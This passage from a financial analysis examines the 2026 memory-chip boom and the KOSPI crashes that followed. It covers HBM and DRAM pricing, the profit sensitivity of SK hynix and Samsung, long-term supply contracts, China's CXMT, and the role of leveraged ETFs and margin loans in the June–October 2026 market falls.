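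Memory could also become too expensive for the customers who pay for the boom. TrendForce expected cloud companies' capital expenditure to rise another 50% in 2027 and memory's share of it to reach 68%. If they spend $100 in 2026, with $47 going to memory, they would spend $150 in 2027, with $102 going to memory. The amount left for everything else, including processors, buildings and power, would fall by about 9%, from $53 to $48. If memory's share were instead 30% in 2026 and 36% in 2027, as Deloitte has it, that amount would grow by 37%.

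If TrendForce's numbers are even roughly right, cloud companies have a strong reason to use less memory per server, which TrendForce lists as one likely response. NVIDIA had reportedly begun to consider HBM stacks of eight layers instead of twelve. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026) reports that SK hynix's managers argued this would let companies build more AI systems from a limited supply of HBM, and that larger chips in each layer would offset much of the reduction. Their argument is plausible while HBM is scarce, but customers who find that their systems run well enough with less memory may not go back to the larger stacks when supply improves.

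### Why memory prices swing

A new memory factory costs $15–20 billion and takes several years to start up, according to CSIS. In November 2025 TrendForce (2025) expected that more investment would add little output in 2026, because the makers had almost no free space in their cleanrooms, the dust-free halls where they make chips. By July 2026 several makers were planning to open new lines in 2027, but TrendForce did not expect substantial output from them before 2028. Companies therefore decide to build when prices are high but get the additional chips years later, when prices may be quite different. Their rivals are usually building at the same time, and in this boom those rivals include the Chinese maker CXMT.

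Reducing output is also difficult. Most of the cost of a memory chip is the factory and its machines, which the company has already paid for. Idling a line saves little beyond materials and power, so each maker does better to keep selling at a low price and hope that its rivals cut production. A wafer spends about three months in the factory, so a cut takes a while to reduce shipments. In the last downturn, Samsung did not announce a significant cut until April 2023, long after prices had begun to fall.

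Three companies make more than 90% of the world's DRAM, which should make it easier for them to limit supply. In June, the research firm IDC (2026) described supply as "more controlled than constrained", because manufacturers had learned from earlier cycles to add capacity cautiously. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reported in late October that makers were restricting shipments and that industry sources expected the leading makers' supply to shrink by 30% to 50% over two or three quarters. The cuts probably affected only some buyers, since the same makers were expanding output for data centers. Limiting supply is also easier to sustain in a shortage, when it costs the companies little, than in a glut.

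Customers then make the swings larger by stockpiling. A cloud company might use 100 units of memory per quarter and keep 25 in reserve. When deliveries become unreliable, it decides to keep 50, so it orders 125 that quarter. Once supply improves, it goes back to a reserve of 25 and orders only 75. Its orders have fallen 40% from their peak, although it still uses 100 units per quarter. A manufacturer that sees only the orders could easily mistake the rise to 125 for growth in the company's memory use.

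It is unclear how much of this happened in 2026. TrendForce's *1Q26 Revenue Ranking among Server DRAM Suppliers* found that buyers were stocking up aggressively, but that stocks at cloud companies and suppliers were falling sharply, which suggests that customers were using nearly everything they could get. By the third quarter, buyers were building reserves to avoid delays in assembling servers, according to TrendForce's *Server DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26*. So some of the demand late in the boom was temporary, though probably not most of it.

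### The downturns of 2018–19 and 2022–23

Cloud companies also played a large part in the first of these two downturns. They bought a lot of server memory in 2017 and 2018, then paused and used up their inventories, even though cloud computing kept growing throughout. The contract price of a standard 8-gigabit DDR4 chip fell 66%, from $8.19 in September 2018 to $2.81 at the end of 2019.

The second downturn followed the pandemic. People had bought laptops, phones and game consoles early, and device makers had filled their warehouses. When sales dropped in 2022, the makers stopped ordering memory. The price of the same kind of chip fell 68%, from $4.10 in the summer of 2021 to $1.30 in September 2023.

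SK hynix's results show how much harder this hit profit than revenue. Profit here is before interest and tax.

| Year | Revenue ($ billion) | Profit or loss ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 36.7 | 19.5 |
| 2019 | 23.2 | 2.3 |
| 2021 | 37.0 | 11.7 |
| 2022 | 34.4 | 3.4 |
| 2023 | 24.9 | −7.8 |
| 2024 | 48.0 | 18.2 |

SK hynix's revenue fell by 37% in the first downturn and by 33% in the second. Its profit fell by 88% in the first, and it made a large loss in the second. Revenue fell less than prices both times because the company shipped more bits each year and sold products other than standard DRAM. Both recoveries were quick by the standards of heavy industry, and HBM for AI processors helped with the second.

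The 2018–19 downturn is the closer precedent for 2026. Memory profits collapsed then even as demand for computing kept growing, because a few large customers spent some quarters using the memory they had already bought.

### What a price cut does to profit

A hypothetical memory maker with revenue of 100 and costs of 30 makes a profit of 70. If its prices fall 20% and it sells the same number of chips, revenue drops to 80 while costs stay at 30, so profit falls to 50. To show the effect of lower volume as well, we can assume that 20 of the 30 in costs are fixed and 10 vary with output.

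| Change | Revenue | Costs | Profit | Change in profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 30 | 70 | – |
| Price −20% | 80 | 30 | 50 | −29% |
| Price −50% | 50 | 30 | 20 | −71% |
| Price −20%, volume −20% | 64 | 28 | 36 | −49% |
| Price −50%, volume −20% | 40 | 28 | 12 | −83% |
| Price −66% | 34 | 30 | 4 | −94% |

The last row uses the price fall of 2018–19. If volume also dropped by 20%, revenue would be 27.2 against costs of 28, and the company would make a small loss.

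When only the price changes, the result follows from a simple rule:

percentage fall in profit = percentage price cut ÷ operating margin

With a margin of 70%, a 20% price cut lowers profit by 20 ÷ 0.70, or 29%. At SK hynix's 80% margin in the third quarter of 2026, profit would fall 25%. At its 42% margin in early 2025, profit would have fallen 48%. A higher margin therefore makes the company's profit less sensitive to a price cut of a given size.

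The danger was that memory prices had a long way to fall. Server DRAM was heading for about six times its mid-2025 price. If the price then halved, it would still be three times as high as in mid-2025, when SK hynix was already very profitable. A company can stay profitable through such a fall, but its shares can still lose much of their value if shareholders had expected the high profits to continue.

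### How NVIDIA, TSMC and Micron compare

NVIDIA depends on AI spending at least as much as the Korean companies do, since it earns most of its revenue from data centers, but it has much more pricing power. Customers can switch between makers of standard DRAM fairly easily because they all follow the same technical standards, while replacing NVIDIA's processors also means rewriting or adapting software. TrendForce expected expensive memory to give NVIDIA a reason to raise its own prices, which would pass the cost of the shortage on to its customers.

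NVIDIA also owns no chip factories. It buys chips from TSMC and memory from SK hynix, Samsung and Micron, and when it sells less it can reduce these purchases, except those it has already committed to. Suppose such a company has revenue of 100 and costs of 34, of which 24 vary with volume. If it sells 20% less at the same price, its profit falls 23%, from 66 to about 51. The memory maker in the table loses 49% of its profit when volume and prices both fall 20%. If memory prices dropped while demand for AI processors held up, NVIDIA would benefit.

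TSMC has enormous fixed costs, as memory makers do, so idle factories hurt it badly. But it makes chips only to customers' orders and designs, so it has no large stock of finished products to sell off cheaply. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, and customers reserve capacity well ahead. TSMC also makes processors for phones, PCs and cars. If AI companies cut their orders, TSMC would lose sales, but its prices probably would not fall by two-thirds.

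Micron is the company most similar to SK hynix. It makes the same products and has almost no business outside memory. A fall in memory prices would hurt both in much the same way, whichever had the better contracts, because they sell in the same world market. But it would affect the KOSPI more than the American indexes, because Samsung and SK hynix made up about half of the KOSPI, while Micron is one of many large companies in the American indexes.

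Samsung has more sources of income than SK hynix. In 2023 Samsung's chip division lost about 14.9 trillion won, but phones, displays and other businesses kept the company in profit, at about 6.6 trillion won. SK hynix had no similar businesses to rely on.

By 2026 that cushion was too small to make much difference. Suppose the chip division's second-quarter profit of 89.2 trillion won fell by 71%, as in the example with a 50% price cut, to about 25.5 trillion. Suppose also that cheaper memory helped Samsung's other businesses return to the 5.6 trillion won they earned in the first quarter of 2025. The whole company would then earn about 31 trillion won, 65% less than before. In a very bad year, the other businesses would keep Samsung from making a loss, but shareholders would still bear most of the fall in profit.

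### What the long-term contracts guarantee

SK hynix argues that the old pattern no longer applies because customers now commit years ahead. By October, it had signed long-term agreements with 14 major customers, including large cloud companies, and was discussing extending the usual five-year term with some of them, according to 杨 (2026), in *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元*. The agreements cover more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028. Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter*, wrote that the boom-and-bust cycle was giving way, at least for now, to something more like a business with contracted sales and limited supply.

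The terms go further than an ordinary supply agreement. SK hynix said in July that customers promise to buy certain volumes and pay deposits, according to Money Today's *SK Hynix Secures Demand Visibility Through Five-Year Long-Term Supply Contract* (2026). That makes it harder for a cloud company to stop ordering for half a year, as several did in 2018 and 2019. It also gives SK hynix a better idea of how much capacity to build. Song Hyun-jong, a manager at the company, said it would expand according to confirmed demand and that its plans were therefore unlikely to lead directly to a glut. But he was speaking only for SK hynix, and prices depend on how much all memory makers build.

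The contracts set a range within which the price can move, rather than a single fixed price, 董 reported. By autumn, the upper limits were already holding some sellers of server DRAM to smaller price increases than the market average, according to 蘇. Investors would most like to know the lower limits, which determine how much a contract protects profits in a downturn.

Suppose the invented memory maker sells half its output under contracts with a minimum price 20% below today's, and the market price falls by 50%. The contracts would bring in 40 and the other half of its output 25, for revenue of 65. After costs of 30, profit would be 35, down 50%. Without the contracts, profit would have fallen by 71%.

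Customers might not keep to the contracts, either. An order worth 100 might have a deposit of 10 and a minimum price of 80. If the market price falls to 50, a customer who walks away loses the deposit and pays 50 elsewhere, for a total of 60 instead of the 80 due under the contract. SK hynix could sue to enforce the purchase, but the customer would be one of its largest, and one it hopes will buy the next generation of HBM. Suppliers in that position often agree to a lower price or a later delivery. This is less likely if the deposit is large or the customer has plenty of cash. Deposits matter most with customers who need new loans to pay for their orders.

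When SK hynix said its DRAM and HBM were "effectively sold out" through 2029, it was counting volumes still under negotiation as well as those already under contract. Managers said these talks were based on customers' specific purchasing plans and were very likely to lead to orders. They also said customers wanted more than twice what SK hynix could supply. That figure probably overstates what customers would buy if memory were plentiful, because in a shortage they often ask for more than they need, expecting to receive only part of it.

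OpenAI's 2025 plans show how far a plan can be from an order. The company reportedly secured agreements for up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, about 40% of world output, according to CSIS. SK hynix's part of this was a letter of intent, The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (2025) reported. A letter of intent normally doesn't oblige anyone to buy. SK hynix said at the time that OpenAI's request was more than twice the world's HBM capacity.

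SK hynix is clearly better able to survive a bad year than it used to be. In 2001, when memory prices fell by 80%, its predecessor lost 5 trillion won and needed help from its creditor banks. At the end of September 2026, SK hynix reportedly had 98.7 trillion won more in cash than in debt. It was also spending heavily on factories, with capital expenditure in the high 40 trillions of won planned for 2026 and significantly more for 2027. The cash protects it from bankruptcy, but the new factories will add to its fixed costs whatever happens to prices.

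Forecasts support the claim that the shortage will last longer than usual, though they differ on how long. SK hynix expects it to continue until 2030. TrendForce expected the DRAM shortage to worsen in 2027 but NAND flash supply to loosen in the second half of that year, as new factories open and consumers buy fewer devices. Forecasters have also been badly wrong in this boom. TrendForce (2026) raised its estimate of the 2026 DRAM market from $404 billion early in the year to $619 billion in May. Forecasts so far have mostly been too low, but estimates that can change by half in a few months offer little certainty about 2028. In October the global investment banks that Lee cited still considered the growth outlook for memory intact.

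Profit growth was likely to slow even if every customer kept its promises. TrendForce expected quarterly increases in the average price of general-purpose DRAM to shrink from 10–15% at the end of 2026 to 0–5% in the second half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Once prices level off, memory makers must rely mainly on selling more chips to increase their profits. SK hynix, whose operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 was more than seven times that of a year earlier, expected DRAM demand to grow by only about 25% in 2027.

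## The crashes of June and July 2026 and the August recovery

On 30 July 2026 the KOSPI closed at 5,593.56, 38.6% below its record close of 22 June. The October crash took the index back to roughly this summer low, and on 15 October it closed 39 points below it. The summer decline came in a series of steep one-day falls. On seven of the nine days in the table, the exchange halted trading on the whole main board, which it had done only six times before 2026.

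| Date | KOSPI close | Change | Samsung | SK hynix | Circuit breaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June | 8,160.59 | −5.54% | −5.8% | −9.3% | No |
| 8 June | 7,484.41 | −8.29% | −10.2% | −7.7% | Yes |
| 23 June | 8,203.84 | −9.99% | −12.3% | −12.5% | Yes |
| 26 June | 8,411.21 | −5.81% | −5.3% | −8.4% | Yes |
| 7 July | 7,656.31 | −4.91% | – | – | Yes |
| 13 July | 6,806.93 | −8.95% | −10.7% | −15.4% | Yes |
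| 20 July | 6,516.27 | −4.46% | −4.3% | −4.2% | No |
| 28 July | 6,023.63 | −10.84% | −13.4% | −14.7% | Yes |
| 29 July | 5,663.24 | −5.98% | −5.2% | −9.6% | Yes |

### June

The trouble began when Broadcom, an American company that designs AI chips for large cloud companies, forecast $16 billion of AI revenue for its third quarter. This was less than investors had hoped, and Broadcom lost more than $285 billion of market value (Park, 2026, *Seoul stocks, won hammered by massive foreign selling*). Broadcom's customers also buy Korean memory, so the disappointing forecast was bad news for Samsung and SK hynix too.

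After the Korean market closed that Friday, strong American jobs figures made a Federal Reserve interest rate increase more likely. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip companies listed in the United States, fell 10%, according to *South Korea's KOSPI craters over 8% as Fed fears spark tech rout* (Business Recorder, 2026). Higher rates make borrowing for data centers more expensive, and SBS Star's *KOSPI and KOSDAQ Hit Circuit Breakers* attributes part of the selling to fears that big technology companies would invest less in AI. When Seoul reopened on Monday 8 June, the circuit breaker took effect at 9:03 a.m., according to *KOSPI plunges 8% on concerns over end of chip earnings cycle* (Jun, 2026).

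Foreigners sold a net 3.52 trillion won of shares on the Friday but only about 0.35 trillion on the Monday, when the index fell further. They had been net sellers for a month by then, partly to rebalance their portfolios, a reason unrelated to chips. If Korean shares double while everything else stays flat, a global fund that wants 5% of its money in Korea ends up with 9.5% there and has to sell. By mid-July foreigners had taken nearly $110 billion out of Korean shares in 2026, largely to rebalance, according to Lee, Kim and Hunter.

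The KOSPI regained 8.2% on 9 June and reached its record on 22 June. That day, SK hynix briefly became more valuable than Samsung for the first time in over 25 years. Financial News' *It's Exactly Like the Peak of the Dot-Com Bubble* (2026) reports that Hana Securities had warned that a new most valuable company without a matching change in profits could mark the peak of a bubble, and had compared it to Cisco overtaking Microsoft in 2000. On 23 June, both stocks had their worst day since 2008.

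Little news explained the fall. American technology shares had dropped overnight, but Han Ji-young, an analyst at Kiwoom Securities, pointed out that oil prices, Treasury yields and the dollar had barely moved. Han blamed profit-taking in chip shares that too many people had bought. Individual investors still bought a net 8.58 trillion won of shares on the Korea Exchange. Including trades on the Nextrade platform, the total was a record 11.11 trillion won (Jun, 2026, *Foreign sell-off in Samsung Electronics, SK hynix drags KOSPI down 10%*).

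The buyers were ahead for two days, as good results from Micron helped the KOSPI recover to 8,930. On Friday 26 June, another wave of profit-taking led to a second circuit breaker in a week, which had never happened before, according to Jun (2026) in *KOSPI slides nearly 6% amid profit-taking in chips*.

### July

Samsung announced record quarterly earnings on 7 July, but the KOSPI fell 4.91% (Lee, 2026, *KOSPI tumbles as Samsung's record earnings fail to lift market*). Share prices already reflected a record quarter, and investors now worried about when such quarters would end.

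SK hynix lost 15.4% on 13 July. Lee Kyung-min, an analyst at Daishin Securities, said in Kwon's *KOSPI Breaks Below 7,000… Seven Circuit Breakers Triggered This Year Alone* (2026) that the companies' business had not deteriorated. Lee blamed weakening belief in the AI story, high valuations, and a vicious circle between nervous investors and leveraged funds. The two chipmakers fell another 9% and 12% on 16 July. By 20 July investors were asking whether spending on data centers would ever produce matching sales, and Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had made some of them wonder how much hardware AI needed. Financial News' *'Sell-side circuit breaker' sends KOSPI down 4.46% to 6,516* (2026) adds the sensible objection that cheaper AI could increase total use, and therefore demand for memory.

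The worst day was Tuesday 28 July, when the KOSPI fell 10.84% after a modest 2.23% fall in the Philadelphia index and the stock market debut of CXMT, a Chinese competitor (Lee, 2026, *'Black Tuesday'*). Samsung and SK hynix made up about 52% of the index and fell by about 14% on average, contributing roughly 7.3 of the 10.84 percentage points. The other companies together lost about 7.4%. In the March crash, by contrast, the rest of the market had fallen further than the chipmakers.

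SK hynix published record results the next morning, but its profit was lower than analysts had expected. It raised planned capital expenditure and gave few details about shareholder returns or prices in the long-term contracts. An eToro analyst said in The Straits Times' *South Korean stocks tumble a second day, sparking trading suspension* (2026) that this left investors uneasy. At its lowest point on 29 July the KOSPI was down 12.6%, at 5,262.77. This intraday low is sometimes given as the bottom of the summer crash, but the index recovered to close at 5,663.24.

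Individuals had bought shares on nearly every bad day since the start of June, including a net 4.32 trillion won on Tuesday. But on Wednesday they sold a net 2.93 trillion won, according to Lee (2026), in *Seoul stocks plunge for 2nd day amid growing panic sell-off*. Institutions bought 3.61 trillion won, but trading was thin, and Hunter, Wee and Lee, in *South Korea $2 trillion stock rout breaks records*, took this as a sign that buyers had largely disappeared. Taiwan's main index fell 4.65% that day and Japan's fell 2.81%. Han, at Kiwoom, said crashes of this size had usually come with a financial crisis, a war or a burst bubble, but saw few clear signs of such a crisis.

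### The Chinese competitor

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker, started in 2016 in Hefei, whose city government kept investing in it through several bad years. The company had accumulated losses of 36.65 billion yuan by the end of 2025, but then expected to earn 50–57 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, according to Zhang (2026), in *IPO, innovation and industry*. The expected profit came from the same shortage that enriched its Korean rivals. In the first quarter, CXMT shipped only 11% more bits, but its average price rose 57%, according to The Investor's *Chinese chipmaker directs $4.4 billion toward conventional memory*.

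CXMT listed in Shanghai on 27 July, raising 12.56 trillion won (about $8.6 billion). The shares closed 466% above their offer price, valuing the company at 3.2 trillion yuan ($471 billion), or around 30 times its annualized first-half profit. SK hynix was trading at five to six times its annualized operating profit.

Counterpoint Research puts CXMT's capacity at 320,000 wafers a month, rising to 420,000 by 2027, and CXMT plans to double its capacity by 2030. Citrini Research estimates that capacity will reach 350,000 by the end of 2026, 25,000 fewer than Micron, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026, research claims*. World output is roughly 2.25 million wafers a month, based on reported figures for OpenAI's 2025 agreements, so CXMT processes about 14% of the world's DRAM wafers. But it earns only about 8% of DRAM revenue, according to The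 Korea Times' *Is CXMT real threat to memory dominance of Samsung, SK hynix?* (2026). Its older technology fits fewer bits on a wafer, and its chips sell for less.

Much of the gap exists because CXMT lacks machines that print with extreme ultraviolet light, or EUV. Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon with light, and a shorter wavelength prints finer lines. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron can use EUV, but only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines, and export controls keep them out of China. CXMT can print fine patterns with older equipment, but it has to do so in several passes, which is more expensive (Fortune, 2026). The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that DDR5 costs CXMT over 30% more per bit to make than it costs the three leaders.

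An analyst cited by The Korea Times put CXMT about three years behind in ordinary DRAM and four in HBM. According to Financial News (2026), CXMT had reportedly sent HBM3 samples to the Chinese technology company Huawei in 2025, while the Korean companies were already supplying NVIDIA with HBM4, two generations later. In SemiAnalysis's model, only about a quarter of CXMT's HBM3 stacks are usable.

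So CXMT was very unlikely to take SK hynix's HBM business soon. It was a bigger threat in ordinary DRAM, where the shortage was small enough for a little extra supply to end it. Another 100,000 wafers a month at CXMT would add about 4% to the world's DRAM wafer output, though less in bits, and demand was growing too. CXMT was also winning server customers, signing a five-year deal worth over $7 billion with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and a $3 billion deal with Tencent.

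The listing gave CXMT money to build faster. It also drew attention to the risk that Korean makers might have to make more of the production cuts in the next glut. CXMT's government shareholders have tolerated years of losses, so it has less reason to cut production when prices fall. Some analysts also saw a warning in the size of the offering, since huge listings by chip companies have often come near the top of a cycle, according to IntelliNews' *Mega Chinese IPO threatens South Korea chip dominance*.

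Eugene Investment & Securities called fears of a peak exaggerated, according to *CXMT's Listing in China Won't Shake Samsung INICS Corporation* (Kim, 2026). It expected memory prices to rise more slowly but thought the shortage would last another one to two years. Nomura Securities' forecast supports this view, because it expected CXMT's share of the DRAM market to grow from about 10% to 18% only by the end of 2028.

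The timing of the crash also weakens the CXMT explanation. On the day of the listing, Samsung rose 1.8%, SK hynix rose 3.4% and the KOSPI gained almost 1% (Lee, 2026, *KOSPI ends slightly higher after intraday swings*). Investors may not have reacted until the next day. More likely, CXMT gave them a good reason to doubt profits in 2028, but other factors determined how sharply they sold on 28 July.

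### Funds that must sell after a fall

One of those other things was a new kind of leveraged ETF, an exchange-traded fund designed to deliver a multiple of a single stock's daily return. To double SK hynix's return, a fund with assets of 100 needs 200 of exposure to the shares, which it gets by borrowing or through derivatives. If the shares fall 10%, the exposure shrinks to 180 and the fund's assets fall to 80. The fund now needs only 160 of exposure, so it must sell 20 to keep its exposure at twice its assets for the next day.

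The same steps give a general rule. Take a fund with assets A and leverage L. After a daily return r, its exposure is LA(1 + r) and its assets are A(1 + Lr), so the exposure it needs is L times that. The difference is what it has to trade:

LA(1 + Lr) − LA(1 + r) = L(L − 1) × A × r

A negative result is a sale. The rule also covers inverse funds, which gain when the share falls and have a negative L.

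| After a 10% fall | Twofold (L = 2) | Threefold (L = 3) | Inverse twofold (L = −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets before | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Assets after | 80 | 70 | 120 |
| Exposure after the fall | 180 | 270 | −180 |
| Exposure needed | 160 | 210 | −240 |
| Trade | Sells 20 | Sells 60 | Sells 60 |

The inverse fund sells as well, because it has made money and has to enlarge its bet against the share. Funds that bet on a rise and funds that bet on a fall therefore trade in the same direction. They all sell after a fall and buy after a rise, usually near the close, which pushes the price further in the direction it has already gone.

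Holders of a twofold fund also lose money when the underlying share swings back and forth. If the share falls 10% and then rises 11.1%, it is back where it started, but the fund goes from 100 to 80 and then to 97.8.

South Korea allowed single-stock leveraged ETFs on Samsung and SK hynix from 27 May 2026, just after the KOSPI passed 8,000. Officials wanted investors to be able to buy at home what they were already buying abroad. A buyer needed only an hour of online training and a deposit of 10 million won, about $7,000, according to AsiaOne's *From euphoria to despair, Korea reckons with stock mania's emotional toll* (2026). Mirae Asset Securities calculated that the 16 leveraged products on the two shares grew from 4.4 trillion won on the first day to 11.9 trillion on 15 July. Both shares traded lower on 15 July than in early June, so most of the growth must have come from new money.

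On 16 July Samsung fell 8.8% and SK hynix 11.5%. Under the rule, if all 11.9 trillion won was in twofold funds, split evenly between the two shares, the funds had to cut their exposure by about 2.4 trillion won that day. Any inverse funds among them would make the figure higher. For comparison, foreigners sold a net 1.69 trillion won of main-board shares on 13 July. Funds listed abroad added to the selling, including one in Hong Kong that tracks SK hynix with twofold leverage and lost more than 30% on 13 July.

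Mirae Asset concluded that losses in these products, and investors getting out of them, had amplified the market's swings. Park Woo-yeol, an analyst at Shinhan Securities, told Lee and colleagues that single-share funds affect the index more in Korea than elsewhere because the two companies make up so much of it. By comparison, NVIDIA makes up only about 7% of the S&P 500. In mid-July, the Bank of Korea was watching whether the funds could distort the market, and the Financial Supervisory Service promised to monitor them. By 29 July, the finance minister, Koo Yun-cheol, was apologizing to lawmakers for introducing the funds without enough thought, and the authorities were preparing tighter rules.

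There are good reasons to think that the funds got too much of the blame, and an apology made under political pressure doesn't show how much they contributed. The March crash came almost three months before the funds existed. A sale of 2.4 trillion won is less than 0.1% of what Samsung and SK hynix were worth. On 29 July the memory maker Kioxia fell 13.9% in Tokyo, more than either Korean company. Because the funds buy after every rise, their daily trading cannot by itself explain a decline that lasted for weeks.

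But the funds' effect on a single afternoon depends less on the size of the companies than on how many people are willing to buy in the last minutes before the close, and in late July few were. The funds probably turned some falls of 6% or 7% into falls of 9% or 10%, though investors would have doubted memory profits even without them.

### Buying shares with borrowed money

Individuals also borrowed directly from their brokers. In the riskiest form of this borrowing, they pay 30% to 40% of the share price up front and must pay the rest two trading days later. If they don't, the broker sells the shares in the next morning's opening auction at whatever price they fetch (Jun, 2026, *KOSPI rout pushes forced stock sales to highest level*).

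A margin loan can run for longer and is secured by the shares. Suppose someone borrows 57 to buy shares worth 100, and the broker requires the shares to be worth at least 1.4 times the loan. If the shares fall 20%, to about 80, they reach that limit, and the customer has to add money or the broker sells them. Noh Dong-gil, an analyst at Shinhan Securities, also put the danger point at a loss of about 20% and said investors often begin to sell voluntarily at around 15%. SK hynix lost 23% over 28 and 29 July. Each forced sale lowers the price a little and brings other borrowers closer to their limits.

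Margin loans for KOSPI and Kosdaq shares together reached 38 trillion won on 29 May. Loans for KOSPI shares alone peaked later, at 29.8 trillion won on 24 June, about 75% more than at the start of the year. The peak came the day after the index fell 10%, which suggests that many people had borrowed to buy shares they thought were cheap. By 14 July, before the worst of the crash, these loans had fallen only to 28 trillion won, although the index was about a quarter below its record.

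Published forced sales were small compared with net sales by foreigners and individuals. On 5 June, brokers' forced sales reached 166.2 billion won, up from 17–33 billion on the preceding days and the most since October 2023. Foreigners' net sales that day were 21 times that amount. On 29 July, forced sales were 61.1 billion won, more than four times as much as before the crash, according to The Korea Times' *'Roller KOSPI'* (2026). Individuals' net sales that day were 48 times the forced sales.

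These figures seem to cover only the short-term purchases that customers failed to pay for. The forced sales on 5 June came to 9.1% of the outstanding debt, which implies debt of about 1.8 trillion won, far less than 38 trillion. The figures leave out sales under ordinary margin loans and sales by investors who sold at a 15% loss to avoid a forced sale at 20%. Borrowing must have caused far more than 61 billion won of selling on 29 July, but it is hard to say how much more.

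### The rebound

On Friday 31 July the KOSPI rose 17.91% to 6,595.45, the largest one-day gain in its history. American technology companies had reported better results than expected, which revived hopes for AI investment, and foreigners bought more than 7 trillion won of Korean shares. This time leveraged funds' trading would have pushed prices up. After a share rises 18%, a twofold fund starting with assets of 100 has to buy 36, and an inverse twofold fund has to buy 108. Inverse funds, which had attracted people who expected the chipmakers to keep falling, were down more than 59% by the close that day.

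Individual investors used the rebound to get out, selling a record amount of shares that Friday, according to *Crushed by Kospi rout, angry Koreans rip Lee* (Lee and Cha, 2026). The KOSPI still ended July down 22%, its worst month since the global financial crisis.

The KOSPI rose fairly little in August. It reached about 6,912 on 27 August, but three-quarters of its rise from the 30 July close had come on 31 July. Strong results from NVIDIA gave it some support, and the won gained about 5% against the dollar between 29 July and 28 August. On 28 August the index fell 1.79% to 6,788.88, even though American chip shares had risen 2.3% the day before. Park (2026) writes in *KOSPI retreats as investors turn cautious ahead of Fed chair's rate clues* that reports of new American tariffs on chips, and on products that contain them, had worried investors.

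### What individual investors had lost

*I Invested Half My Severance Pay and Lost 10 Million Won* (Kim, 2026) cites The Wall Street Journal for the largest loss figure quoted, a $2.5 trillion fall in the market's total value over six weeks. That figure includes the losses of foreigners, pension funds and founding families, and it doesn't account for what each investor paid for their shares. At the end of July, Samsung's shares were still worth more than four times their price at the start of 2025, and SK hynix's nearly ten times, so people who had bought early still had large gains.

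The losses fell on investors who bought late. Individuals bought about 78 trillion won of KOSPI shares in May and June. If they bought at an average index level of 8,000 and held, their losses were about 23 trillion won at the 30 July close and about 12 trillion won on 28 August. The true figures are probably higher, because many of them preferred the two chipmakers, whose shares were both more than 20% cheaper on 28 August than on 5 June.

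Leveraged funds did more damage. Citigroup estimated on 28 July that individuals had lost $38.7 billion (about 54 trillion won) on them, according to *Reuters Highlights KOSPI's 30% Plunge… Aftermath of Leveraged Investing* (Sin, 2026). That is more than four times what the single-share funds in Korea were worth in mid-July, so the estimate almost certainly includes other leveraged funds, such as those that track whole indexes or are listed abroad. It may also count the loss of earlier gains, and it was published before the rebound.

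Some investors lost most of what they had put in. An accountant in Seoul who had made 40% on SK hynix shares moved about $29,000 into a leveraged fund tied to the same company and was left with about $9,000. A 24-year-old student told Lee and colleagues of turning 10–20 million won into 300 million with margin loans and then losing it. Others moved their money to safety. Deposits at the five largest banks grew by more than 24 trillion won in the month to the end of July, and the cash customers held at brokers for buying shares fell by more than 32 trillion won over two months.

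## What investors feared by mid-October: interest rates, AI debt and the chip outlook

Before the October slide began, the KOSPI stood at 7,003.74, about 3% above its level at the end of August. It lost 20.7% over the seven sessions from 6 to 15 October. Market reports attributed the fall to rising interest rates, doubts about who would pay for AI data centers, and the Chinese memory maker CXMT. Such explanations come after the price has moved, so it helps to compare the timing of the news with the timing of the falls. Seoul stops trading at 3:30 p.m., hours before New York opens, so Korean shares cannot react to news from the American trading day until the next morning.

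### The highest bond yields in decades

A bond's yield is the yearly return an investor gets by buying the bond at its current price. When investors sell bonds, prices fall and yields rise. Lenders use the yield on ten-year US Treasury notes as a starting point when they set rates for riskier borrowers.

That yield reached 5.04% on 15 September, its highest since July 2007, according to Xinhua's *US 10-year treasury yield hits highest level since 2007 amid inflation fears* (2026). Investors were worried about expensive oil, the war with Iran and heavy government spending. The Federal Reserve then raised its interest rate for the first time since 2023. By 28 September, faltering talks between the United States and Iran had revived fears about oil, and the yield was back at its highs, according to Ruberry's *Bond selloff deepens on oil fears* (2026). CNBC's *10-year Treasury note yield hits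 highest level since 2002* (Conlon and Bhaimiya, 2026) reported that the yield reached 5.35% on 7 October, the highest since 2002 and up 0.6 percentage points from the end of July.

The KOSPI's first fall was 0.89% on 6 October, amid concern about these yields, according to Yonhap's *Seoul shares end lower on tech losses amid rising bond yields* (2026). SK hynix lost 3.7% that day. But American technology shares faced the same yields, and the Nasdaq had risen 1.05% the night before, according to Yonhap's *Seoul shares down late Tuesday morning on tech losses* (2026). A few hours after Seoul closed, the S&P 500 reached an all-time high.

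Yields then fell for a while, but Korean shares kept falling. The ten-year yield was about 5.27% on 6 October and below 5.17% just before the inflation report on 14 October. Between the Seoul closes on those two days, the KOSPI lost another 13.4%. High yields may have made investors more nervous about everything else, but rising yields cannot explain that part of the slide.

### What a higher rate costs a data center

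Suppose a company builds a data center for $10 billion and borrows $8 billion of that, to be repaid in five equal yearly payments. At an interest rate r,

yearly payment = loan × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻⁵)

Suppose also that renting out the computing power brings in $2.2 billion a year after electricity, staff and other running costs. The amounts below are in millions of dollars.

| Interest rate | Interest in the first year | Yearly payment | Left for the owners |
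|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 640 | 2,004 | 196 |
| 8.15% | 652 | 2,012 | 188 |
| 8.6% | 688 | 2,035 | 165 |
| 12% | 960 | 2,219 | −19 |

The second row adds 0.15 percentage points, roughly the jump in the ten-year yield on 14 October. The third adds 0.6 points, the yield's rise between late July and 7 October. That raises the yearly payment by only 1.6% but leaves the owners with 16% less, because most of the income already goes to lenders.

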